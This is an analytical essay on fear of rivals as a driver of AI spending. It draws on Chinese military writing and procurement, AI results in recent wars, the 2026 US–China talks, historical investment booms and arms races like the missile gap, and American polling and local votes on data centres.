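*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, examined every article in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. The 140 articles, published between 1988 and 2022, were mostly by people at military institutes, universities and companies. In the first article, Qian Xiaojiang argued that American progress should give China "some sense of urgency". Chinese defence writers then showed little interest in the subject for almost three decades.

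Interest in AI grew quickly from 2015. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to stay ahead of China and Russia through new technology. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and the White House published two reports on AI. China released its own national AI plan in 2017, and some foreign analysts noticed that it closely resembled the American reports.

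Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. Most of the writers wanted China to act urgently. Some argued that armies would have to adopt AI despite doubts about its safety and reliability, and complained that China's military was moving too slowly. A few thought it trailed Israel and Russia as well. Hu Xiaofeng, of the National Defence University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wrote in 2016 that an army behind in machinery could catch up by buying new equipment, but that if it fell behind in AI, "we may never catch up", because a war might come first. This is the fear behind pre-emption, and like Hegseth's strategy, it assumes that war may be close.

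The study probably overstates how widespread this fear was. People who write articles about military AI tend to believe in it, and some work for companies that would build it. The articles are also public and do not represent official policy. Two of the few sceptics, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned in 2022 that adopting AI with a vague understanding of it could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

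Some of the Chinese interest had little to do with being threatened. The most cited of the 140 articles is about how AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, worked and what an army could do with the same methods. Chinese writers also treated the United States as a model to copy, which is closer to herding.

Americans are less sure of their lead than these writers were. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution think tank doubted that anyone was "really confident" that the United States was ahead in military AI, according to The Star's *The AI race*. In the same article, Sam Bresnick, who studies the Chinese military at Georgetown University, said many people in the Pentagon were worried about how much military equipment China could manufacture, and how quickly. That worry has more to do with drones than with frontier models, so the two sides may be comparing different things.

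More recent Chinese writing focuses on "intelligentised" warfare, the PLA's term for using AI throughout its operations. The PLA considers this essential to its aim of matching or exceeding the American military by mid-century, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026). That aim could reflect a desire for superiority or for safety, since a state that only wanted to be safe might be satisfied with matching the United States, and a cautious one might want to exceed it for a margin of safety.

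Wang Ronghui, a well-known PLA scholar, has developed a theory of "dissipative warfare", which would use AI to spread disorder through an enemy's military, political and economic systems faster than the enemy could restore order. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, reads it as a plan to exploit the time that Western armies spend on human review, and concludes that Chinese planners are designing around Western rules. Two newspaper articles by one scholar are weak evidence for that conclusion. Wang has also argued that winning takes human initiative and creativity, according to the Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026), which describes a continuing debate within the PLA about how far to rely on AI.

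### What the Chinese military asks suppliers for

Procurement notices are better evidence of motives than articles, because an army expects to pay for what it requests. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and read a large share of those about command, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting.

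Many of the PLA's requests were aimed at American strengths. It wanted better ways to find US ships and submarines, and technology to counter US satellites. Such systems could help China defend its coast or attack Taiwan, so the requests do not show whether China is seeking safety or superiority.

Other requests had domestic causes. The PLA wants AI to advise its commanders partly because it distrusts the judgement of its own officers, a problem it would have even if the Pentagon bought no AI. Units also asked for software to recognise people by their faces or their walk, and to rate how risky phone users were based on the websites they had registered on. Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by purpose, so the share made in response to American capabilities is unknown.

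Most of the projects were small, and many had to be finished within three to six months. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, published by CSET, the Georgetown centre where all three researchers work, found 2,857 contract awards over the same two years. They went to 1,560 organisations, nearly four-fifths of which won only one. The PLA seems to be funding many small projects to find out what works. A panicking army would be more likely to place large orders for untested systems. However, both studies used only public documents, so they could have missed large secret orders.

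The 9,000 requests also cover drones, virtual reality and data storage, so the total is weak evidence about frontier AI. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* provides more direct evidence, describing requests for language models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate documents, extract information and analyse flight paths. Another wanted one to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. In six months of 2025, dozens of procurement documents called for tools built on DeepSeek's models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

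The PLA sometimes asks for less than the strongest model. In May 2025 one of its laboratories requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which American export rules restrict, to use with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model. Both were far smaller than the companies' largest models. The laboratory may have considered them good enough, or it may have been unable to get enough chips for anything bigger.

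McFaul and Bresnick were arguing for limits on chip sales to China, so they had a reason to choose striking examples. They acknowledge that the notices cannot show how widely the PLA has adopted AI.

### What AI has done in recent wars

Armies may also want AI because they have seen it work. The table gives some of the most widely quoted results. The Lancet and Bumblebee figures come from Ruzic, and those for Israel and the United States come from Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*. The figure for Ukrainian guidance software comes from a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.

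| System | Reported result | Basis | Type of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones with guidance software | Successful attacks rose from 10–20% to 70–80% | Interviews and public sources | Narrow |
| Russian Lancet drones | About 2,800 strikes by mid-2024, and a 77.7% hit rate | Public trackers for the strikes, a Russian claim for the hit rate | Narrow |
| Bumblebee drones in Ukraine | More than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 | A count of flights, not hits | Narrow |
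| Israel's Gospel | 100 targets a day, up from 50 a year | A former head of the Israeli military | Narrow |
| Maven in a test | 20 people did the work of 2,000 | A comparison with the 2003 Iraq war | Narrow |
| Maven with Claude in Iran | Over 1,000 targets selected in 24 hours | News reports | Narrow and frontier |

The case for AI guidance on drones is strong even if the figures are exaggerated, because jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Ukraine would want this guidance whether or not Russia had it. Suppose a drone costs $500 and 15% of attacks succeed, so each success costs about $3,300. A $300 guidance module would pay for itself if it raised the success rate to 24%, and at 75% each success would cost less than $1,100.

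The Lancet figures are weaker evidence about AI, because human operators can also guide the drones and the figures don't separate out the software's contribution. Russia also has an obvious reason to overstate its hit rate, and trackers that depend on published footage will miss many failures. Even if only one in five hit its target, Lancets at about $35,000 each would still be a bargain against equipment worth millions. Russia achieved these results under sanctions without needing a frontier model, using smuggled Nvidia modules small enough to fit in a drone.

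The targeting figures do not show whether the software chooses the right targets. Israel has also used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that it was wrong in about 10% of cases and had marked as many as 37,000 people. If both figures are right, about 3,700 of those people were marked by mistake. Critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The White House maintained that every target was legitimate.

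Only the last row of the table involves a frontier model, and how much the model contributed is unclear. The study describing the Maven test came out before Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude to defence agencies, so older AI probably accounts for most of the staff savings. Even the 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran are roughly what computer vision could already handle, according to the official Steckler cites.

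Soldiers did use the system heavily. Späth reports that Maven processed up to 20 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in a day, about as many as 80,000 heavy civilian users would use. This suggests they found the language model useful, though it does not show that the model improved their decisions.

When a rival uses AI successfully, it is hard to tell whether a military that follows is responding to AI's proven usefulness or to fear of the rival. In April 2026 the PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, called the American and Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point" and urged faster adoption of AI, according to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. The campaign gave Chinese officers reason to think both that AI could be useful and that the United States might have become more dangerous. Ukraine's drones are a better comparison because Ukraine does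 not threaten China. If the PLA copied Ukraine as eagerly as it copies the United States, usefulness would be the better explanation.

### States that can do without the frontier

Späth argues that there are two separate contests. The United States and China are competing to lead, and he thinks the winner will gain a decisive advantage. Other states cannot realistically control every stage of AI production, from chips to finished models, however much they spend. But they do not need to, because models that anyone can download have repeatedly come close to the frontier within months. They instead have to choose which suppliers to depend on and on what terms.

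Ukraine shows why those terms matter. Its forces use software from Palantir, an American company, to combine satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to pressure its government. A country in that position fears being cut off, as Anthropic does, so it has good reason to develop its own drones and software even if American products are better.

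Britain's reasons have more to do with its allies. Its *Strategic Defence Review* (2025) puts NATO first, and the government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces. Fear of falling behind allies can also drive spending. If the United States and other allies fight with shared data and fast software, a country that cannot connect to them will have less to contribute and less influence over joint plans.

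Britain also learns by helping Ukraine. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, called Ukraine "a laboratory for war" and said that British drone deliveries had risen from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025, Ruzic reports. He wanted Britain to buy equipment in two years instead of six. This responds to what has worked in Ukraine and does not require Britain to build a frontier model.

Späth's argument has two weaknesses. First, smaller states can follow closely only while developers keep releasing strong models, and some of the best, including DeepSeek's, are Chinese, which may make them unacceptable to NATO armies. Second, his reasoning also applies to the two leading states. If a model a few months old is good enough for Britain, it may be good enough for the PLA, and leading at the frontier would then matter less than he assumes. The PLA's requests for modest DeepSeek and Alibaba models support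 this possibility.

### What the 2026 talks settled

The United States and China have discussed limits on AI while continuing to compete. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

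Bessent's own words leave the scope unclear, because he also said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", a much narrower limit. Xinhua, China's state news agency, was vaguer still, quoting Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement. Neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

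Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a narrower but firmer agreement when they met in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

China may have conceded little in the November agreement. In March, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin had already said that humans must lead in military uses of AI. He also opposed using AI to pursue absolute military superiority, according to MLex (2026). A rival would therefore learn little about China's intentions from its promise to do what it already claimed to do.

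The agreement suggests that both governments fear losing control of a war, or want others to think so, but it doesn't address the fear of falling behind. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) reports that Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" and that the best defence against Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries.

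American officials regard the chip restrictions as defensive, but Chinese leaders can just as easily see them as an attempt to keep China permanently behind. China has a strong reason to respond by making its own chips. Bessent said China was already doing so and had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy.

Jervis thought that inspection could reduce this kind of fear, as could dividing a large bargain into small steps so that neither side would lose much if the other cheated. Human control is hard to inspect, because an observer who sees a missile strike cannot tell whether a person or a program approved it. The incident channel is more promising, because each report would be a small test of good faith and a government that concealed an accident would risk being found out.

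## What earlier investment booms and arms races show

Several earlier investment booms and arms races have ended, so historians can examine what decision-makers feared, whether they were right, and whether they stopped investing or arming once they had less reason to be afraid. Nobody can predict from these cases how the AI boom will end, because AI differs from all of them.

The table compares the investment booms by their size relative to the economy. The figure for the 1830s railways comes from Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010), the one for the 1840s railways from Campbell and Turner's *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (2015), and the one for mobile-phone licences from Binmore and Klemperer's *The Biggest Auction Ever*. The other two come from Wachter and Wachter.

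| Boom | Height | Share of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s | 1838 and 1839 | About 2% a year |
| British railways, 1840s | 1847 | 6.7% |
| US telecommunications | Late 1990s | About 1.5% |
| British 3G phone licences | April 2000 | 2.5%, in a single sale |
| Five hyperscalers | 2026, forecast | 2.4% of US GDP |

### Railways built to keep rivals out

In 1843 just over 40 companies ran Britain's railways. Traffic grew quickly over the next two years and dividends rose, so promoters rushed to propose new railways, an estimated 1,263 of them in the autumn of 1845. Private investors paid for almost all the construction. In 1847 they spent about £44 million, nearly as much as the national government's budget and more than twice what Britain spent on its armed forces, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

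Managers of the established railway companies feared that if they did not build a line, someone else would. In 1843 the London and South Western Railway owned the only route from London to Southampton, a distance of 80 miles. By 1850 passengers could take the Great Western to Basingstoke and change there, which made the journey only eight miles longer. With a short extension, the Great Western could compete for most of the fare.

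Campbell and Turner tested how much this threat mattered. They found the shortest route between every pair of stations, then removed each stretch of line in turn to see whether passengers had an alternative. From this they estimated how much competition each established company would have faced in 1850 if it had merged with others but built nothing. The companies that would have faced the most competition built the most. The sample is small, but nobody has yet run a comparable test for the hyperscalers.

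Returns on the new lines were poor. Dividends fell from 7% of the shares' face value in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850, and share prices fell by two-thirds. The York and North Midland Railway earned 10.1% on its older lines in 1850 and lost 0.3% on those it had added during the mania. Campbell and Turner still think the managers chose well. They compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma and point out that companies with larger networks earned more on their capital than smaller ones did. The evidence on network size is weaker than their test of rivalry, because companies with the best original routes may have found it easier to expand.

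McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, argues that railway managers failed their shareholders. By his account, the established companies began the expansion in 1843 and 1844, before the flood of new proposals. They paid for it by offering new shares to existing shareholders, whose high returns depended on these offers. If he is right, fear of newcomers cannot explain how the expansion began, though it may explain why the companies found it hard to stop. Odlyzko puts more blame on investors, who ignored reliable figures showing that there would not be enough traffic.

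Railway spending continued well after investors lost confidence. Share prices crashed in October 1845, yet Parliament approved a record 4,538 miles of railway in 1846, and construction peaked in 1847. Shareholders had paid only part of the price of their shares and owed the rest in instalments. Many also thought it better to finish a line and earn a small return than to abandon it and earn nothing. Hyperscalers with years of leases and purchase commitments could face the same choice.

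The novelist Charlotte Brontë was among the investors who lost money. Her York and North Midland railway shares, first priced at £50, rose to £120 and then fell to £20 by the end of 1849. Passengers did better, because the average passenger paid about a quarter less by the end of the 1840s. Passenger numbers rose by 180% during the decade, while the companies' receipts from them rose by only 109%.

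### Fibre-optic cable and phone licences

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid more than 80 million miles of fibre-optic cable across the United States, according to Fortune (2025). Many of them believed a claim by WorldCom, one of the largest, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow about 25,000-fold in four years. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year, which meant 16-fold growth over the same period.

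The fibre boom is better evidence of a bad forecast than of fear of rivals, because a monopoly that believed WorldCom's forecast would also have laid too much cable. Technical progress then made the surplus much larger. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew about fivefold, not far above the fourfold growth in demand, but new equipment allowed each fibre to carry about 100 times as much data. Deseret News reported that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was in use in June 2001.

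Fear of rivals is easier to see in the auctions of licences for 3G, the third generation of mobile phones. In April 2000, 13 companies bid for five British licences. The auction raised £22.5 billion, and each of the four existing mobile operators won a licence. Some telecommunications firms believed they had to get into 3G or "get left behind in the mobile market", according to IJGlobal's *Cash or Credit?*.

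As with AI, defending an existing business can justify spending far more than the new business is worth. An operator that would lose a £6 billion business without 3G could rationally bid up to £8 billion for a licence that would add only £2 billion in new business. A London School of Economics (LSE) blog post suggests that existing operators may have bid this way. It also gives other possible reasons for the high prices, including the "winner's curse", in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize wins. The NAO, Britain's public spending watchdog, noted that the auction coincided with a record high in telecommunications shares, so easy money probably also played a part.

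The operators were right that people would want the internet on their phones, but most customers didn't until smartphones spread several years later. The boom ended when share prices fell and indebted companies could no longer raise money. Companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $5 trillion in market value between 2000 and 2002, according to EBSCO's *Dot-com bubble*. The British government kept the £22.5 billion, and internet users got cheap capacity.

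### Useful bubbles and forgotten successes

John Turner, who co-wrote the railway study, calls this kind of boom a "useful bubble". He told Barron's, in the article Mint republished, that the rush of money built railways and internet infrastructure quickly, and that society benefited even where investors did not.

*Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) explains why it might take a mania to get new technologies built. A company that succeeds with a new technology soon attracts imitators, and their competition passes most of the benefit on to customers. Sensible investors who foresee this may not invest. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovating companies in the United States kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. But his figure counts only profit above the ordinary return on capital, so a company could keep a tiny share of the value and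 still do as well as any other business. The estimate therefore does not show that innovation needs investors who are willing to lose money.

The railways also show why "useful" is a low standard. William Quinn, who wrote a history of bubbles with Turner, told Harford that Britain ended up with a very inefficient network, while much of Europe planned its railways centrally. Britain had considered doing the same. In 1844 a Railway Board began reviewing proposals with a national network in mind, but Parliament ignored more than a third of its recommendations, and the board was gone by mid-July 1845. Britain would have built railways anyway, so the fair comparison is between the network it got and a better-planned one.

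A bubble's usefulness also depends on how long its assets last. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, gives his impression that companies never used much of the fibre from around 2000, because better fibre came on the market. In some cases they pulled the new fibre through empty pipes left over from the boom. The AI equivalents of those pipes would be buildings and power connections, which could still be valuable after the chips inside were obsolete.

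BIS compares AI with four earlier booms: canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dotcom boom. In each, a real technological breakthrough attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify, and a recession followed. The comparison is a fair warning, but booms become famous because they crash, so a list of famous booms makes crashes look inevitable. Odlyzko found this bias in a standard history of financial manias by Charles Kindleberger, who deliberately left out episodes that did not end in a major crisis.

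Odlyzko's counterexample is the British railway mania of the 1830s. It was speculative, many people ridiculed it, and share prices collapsed. Investors kept paying for construction anyway, through a depression and several financial panics, and by the mid-1840s they were earning more than they could have elsewhere. By the end of 1843, a shareholder in the London and South Western who had met every demand for money had paid in £95.50 and owned shares worth £172. For most of the first two and a half years, those shares had been worth less than the shareholder had paid in.

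The fall in Alphabet's share price in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that its spending is a mistake. But Odlyzko also thinks the success of the 1830s railways was a major cause of the losses of the 1840s, because investors learned from it to ignore sceptics.

Booms that crashed did very different amounts of damage. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* says that the end of an American electronics bubble in the 1960s hardly affected the economy, while the end of a railway bubble in the 1870s led to the longest slump in American history. The damage depends partly on who bears the losses. Quinn observes that a crash does limited damage if banks have stayed out of the boom, as they did in the 1840s.

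### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear weapon to the United States. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough of these intercontinental missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack. In August 1958 American intelligence officially estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 of them in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. By early 1960 the forecast for the middle of 1961 had fallen to between 140 and 200.

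The Soviet Union actually had four intercontinental ballistic missiles, according to Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser at the time, whom Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl quote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). The United States had about forty. The declassified estimate of September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, but the United States was ahead on either figure.

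The early estimates had some basis. They described what Soviet factories could produce if the government gave missiles top priority, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had found no large missile force, but they had photographed only part of the country. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap but could not say why without revealing the flights.

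Several groups also gained from the belief. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, made higher estimates than the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. John F. Kennedy and other Democrats used the gap to attack Eisenhower's record. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, got some of his alarming figures from an executive at Convair, which built the Atlas missile. These interests help explain why the doubts of the Army and Navy had so little influence, though they do not prove that anyone was lying.

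In November 1957 a committee of outside experts recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. That was more than a year's defence budget, and Eisenhower rejected most of it. Kennedy became president in January 1961 and accelerated the missile programmes. By September, satellite photographs had shown that the missile gap did not exist, and in October his administration announced that the United States was ahead.

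The build-up continued, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. The defence department under Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had settled on most of these after learning that the missile gap was imaginary. Yet McNamara said in 1967 that the country would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), attributed the final numbers largely to bargaining with Congress and with an Air Force that wanted many more.

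The atomic bomb programme also outlived the fear that started it. Many of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb were afraid that Germany would build one first. German leaders decided against a crash programme in June 1942, and Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left the American project on moral grounds. The others were close to success by then, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

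In both cases, the American programmes had gained budgets, staff and new purposes by the time the original fear disappeared. So if AI spending continued after a rival credibly stopped, fear could still have helped start it.

### When the fear was right

German rearmament in the 1930s prompted what CEPA, an American think tank, describes as last-minute build-ups in Britain and the United States. British leaders particularly feared German bombers. Britain's defence spending rose from about 2.5% of national income in 1933 to about 7% in 1938, and much of the increase went on fighter aircraft and a chain of coastal radar stations. Both were essential in the summer of 1940, when the German air force tried to defeat the Royal Air Force before a planned invasion.

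British leaders were right about the danger but wrong about many details. In March 1935 Hitler falsely told British ministers that his air force was already as large as theirs, and the bluff helped persuade Britain to expand its own faster. In 1937 British planners expected German bombing to kill 600,000 people in 60 days, about ten times as many as it killed in the whole war. This exaggerated fear of bombing made ministers readier to give in to Hitler at Munich in 1938.

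Britain's choice of weapons mattered as much as its fear. Fighters and radar would have been useful even if the German air force had been much weaker, and they threatened German cities far less than bombers did. The United States' thousand nuclear missiles were a much worse purchase, because the Soviet Union had only four.

### False races, and the case for believing in them

Belfield and Ruhl conclude from the missile gap and the German bomb that experts can wrongly believe they are in a race, sprint when they don't need to, and regret it. Each sprint also brought a very dangerous weapon into the world sooner. Belfield and Ruhl accept that some sprints are justified, and that the scientists of 1942 were right to start theirs given how little they knew. They advise spending more on finding out what a rival is really doing. AI makes this harder, because a government can easily fake progress.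 An army could stage an impressive demonstration of an AI system that fails in combat, whereas Khrushchev had to hide his lack of missiles.

The strongest reply is that states also underestimate their rivals. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Albert Wohlstetter compared American forecasts from the 1960s with the missiles the Soviet Union later deployed and found that the forecasts were usually too low. Analysts had apparently overcorrected after the embarrassment of the missile gap. A policy of doubting every claimed arms race would have failed in both the 1930s and the 1960s.

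Rivals may not return restraint either. Kroenig (2022), in *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity*, questions the common view that states build up their arsenals mainly in reaction to each other. The United States stopped adding land-based missiles in 1967, but the Soviet Union carried on and had about 1,500 by 1972, well above the American total. This is an imperfect test, because the United States began fitting several warheads to each missile in 1970, so Soviet leaders never saw it stop competing. The episode is still evidence against assuming that China would slow its AI programme if America slowed its own.

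Belfield and Ruhl's view of AI has partly held up. In 2022 they called some warnings about an "AI gap" with China frothy, because the United States and its allies led in chips, research and talent. The United States is still ahead, but Emil Michael estimates its lead at six to 12 months, which is small enough that it is not foolish to worry about losing it.

### Where AI differs

AI equipment ages much faster than a railway. Trains still run on many of the routes built in the 1840s, but Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years. If demand for AI arrived ten years late, as demand for some railways and phone networks did, most of today's chips would be worthless by then. So if an AI bubble left behind anything useful, it would have to be mainly buildings, power supplies, software and skills.

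Strong revenue from existing data centres is only limited evidence about how those opening in 2028 will perform. AI companies already have paying customers, unlike many dotcom companies, and their data centres are busy, unlike the fibre networks of 2001. But the railways of 1845 also had paying customers. Between 1842 and 1846, the receipts of the ten largest railway companies grew by 42%, while their networks grew by only 25%. The trouble came from the lines they built next, which often duplicated existing routes or served places with fewer people. The typical district that gained its first station between 1843 and 1850 had about a quarter fewer people than the typical district that already had one.

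Frontier AI also connects commercial and military competition more closely than railways or missiles did. In 1961 the American government paid for its missiles and decided how many to buy. Private companies pay for most AI computing capacity, and several of them sell the same models to banks and to the Pentagon. Proof that China was far behind would remove one reason for military spending, but it would not stop Amazon from competing with Microsoft. If an investment bust threatened a major AI supplier, officials who feared China would have a reason to rescue it, and lenders who expect a rescue may lend too freely.

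The largest difference may be that AI could speed up its own development. BIS notes that steam engines, electricity and computers gave workers better tools, while AI might also produce new ideas and improve itself, though BIS treats this only as a possibility. A railway company that opened a line six months before its rival gained little more than six months of fares. An AI developer with a six-month lead might use its model to extend that lead, which would make the fear of falling behind much better founded than it was in 1845. Faster development might also make the developer's own chips obsolete sooner.

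## How much public concern and media narratives matter

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Meanwhile, the five hyperscalers were on course to double their capital expenditure in a year. Public concern has not stopped the boom, but it could still slow it or make it more expensive, and news coverage could strengthen either the concern or the enthusiasm.

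### What people want, and how much they care

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that recruited people at random. All five found more negative than positive views of AI. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. But 37% chose a middle answer, so many people have no firm view.

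Poll answers about AI's worst outcomes depend heavily on wording. In September, 73% of poll respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In an October poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The two results are compatible because people can worry about a disaster they consider unlikely.

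In July 2023, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). A think tank that favours caution paid for that poll, and its question differed from the one in the 2026 poll, so the two can't show a trend. But a large majority probably did favour slowing down in 2023, and the five hyperscalers have since raised their spending about fivefold.

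Attitudes toward AI differ between countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that 35% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 10% a positive one, while most called the effect mixed. Ipsos' 32-country *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Public pressure might therefore slow American companies but not Asian ones, which is a common argument against giving in to it.

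Most Americans seem unpersuaded by that argument. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The question probably exaggerated the gap, because people who wanted rapid progress for other reasons, such as better medicine, had no answer that fit. But the October 2026 poll also found that slightly fewer than half thought it highly important for the government to compete with China over AI, while about 8 in 10 thought it highly important to keep AI under human control. The argument is more persuasive for AI-enabled weapons. In Gallup's 2025 poll, more Americans supported developing them if other nations did so first.

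Concern puts pressure on politicians only if it affects votes, and for most voters AI comes well below the economy. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, ranking it 11th of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84%. After the election on 3 November, Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reported that about a quarter of voters considered AI a crucial factor. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites a poll in which less than 1% named AI and data centres as their most important issue. In Gallup's September *Most Important Problem* survey, which asked Americans to name the country's biggest problem in their own words, 1% mentioned computers or technology.

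Politicians can therefore ignore most worries about AI with little risk, but worries about data centres are more dangerous to ignore. Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported building data centres near them, while only 8% liked such leaders for it. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, 44% disliked these leaders and 14% liked them.

### Local opposition to data centres

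On 3 November, voters in ten states voted on 41 local data-centre measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts range from nearly 40 to 47 measures. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, puts the total at about 266,000 votes, 77% of them for restrictions. Midterm electorates usually exceed 100 million, so this is a tiny share, and most of the towns that voted were places where people had already organised. But opposition is similar in national polls. In an August survey cited in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities.

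In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, campaigners needed only 212 valid signatures to start a vote on limiting large data centres, and got 229, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. More than 76% of voters then supported the limit.

Several organisations count the data centre projects that opponents stop. *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports figures from Heatmap, a news and data company, and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports figures from Relae, another tracker. Data Center Watch also includes delayed projects, both in *Q1 2026* (2026) and in its second-quarter count, which is reported in *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026).

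| Counted by | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Value, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 |
| Relae | July to September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 |
| Heatmap | July to September | Cancelled | – | $130 |
| Heatmap | January to September | Cancelled | – | $260 |

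Heatmap's figure for the same three months is twice Relae's. Heatmap considers its total too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

Comparing these sums with the growth in spending greatly overstates their effect on investment. The five hyperscalers expect to spend $374 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, and $260 billion is about 70% of that. But a project's value can cover many years of construction and equipment, while the capital expenditure figures are annual. Uptime Institute's *UII UPDATE 472* (2026) also reports that cancellations usually come very early, while developers are still acquiring land or seeking permission. In the cases it examined from the first six weeks of 2026, nobody had yet invested in physical infrastructure.

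Developers can also build a cancelled project somewhere else. Suppose a developer that needs one $10 billion data centre applies in three towns, and two refuse. A tracker could record $20 billion of cancelled investment even though the developer still builds the data centre it needed. If land costs more in the third town and raises the project's total cost to $10.5 billion, opposition will have increased capital expenditure.

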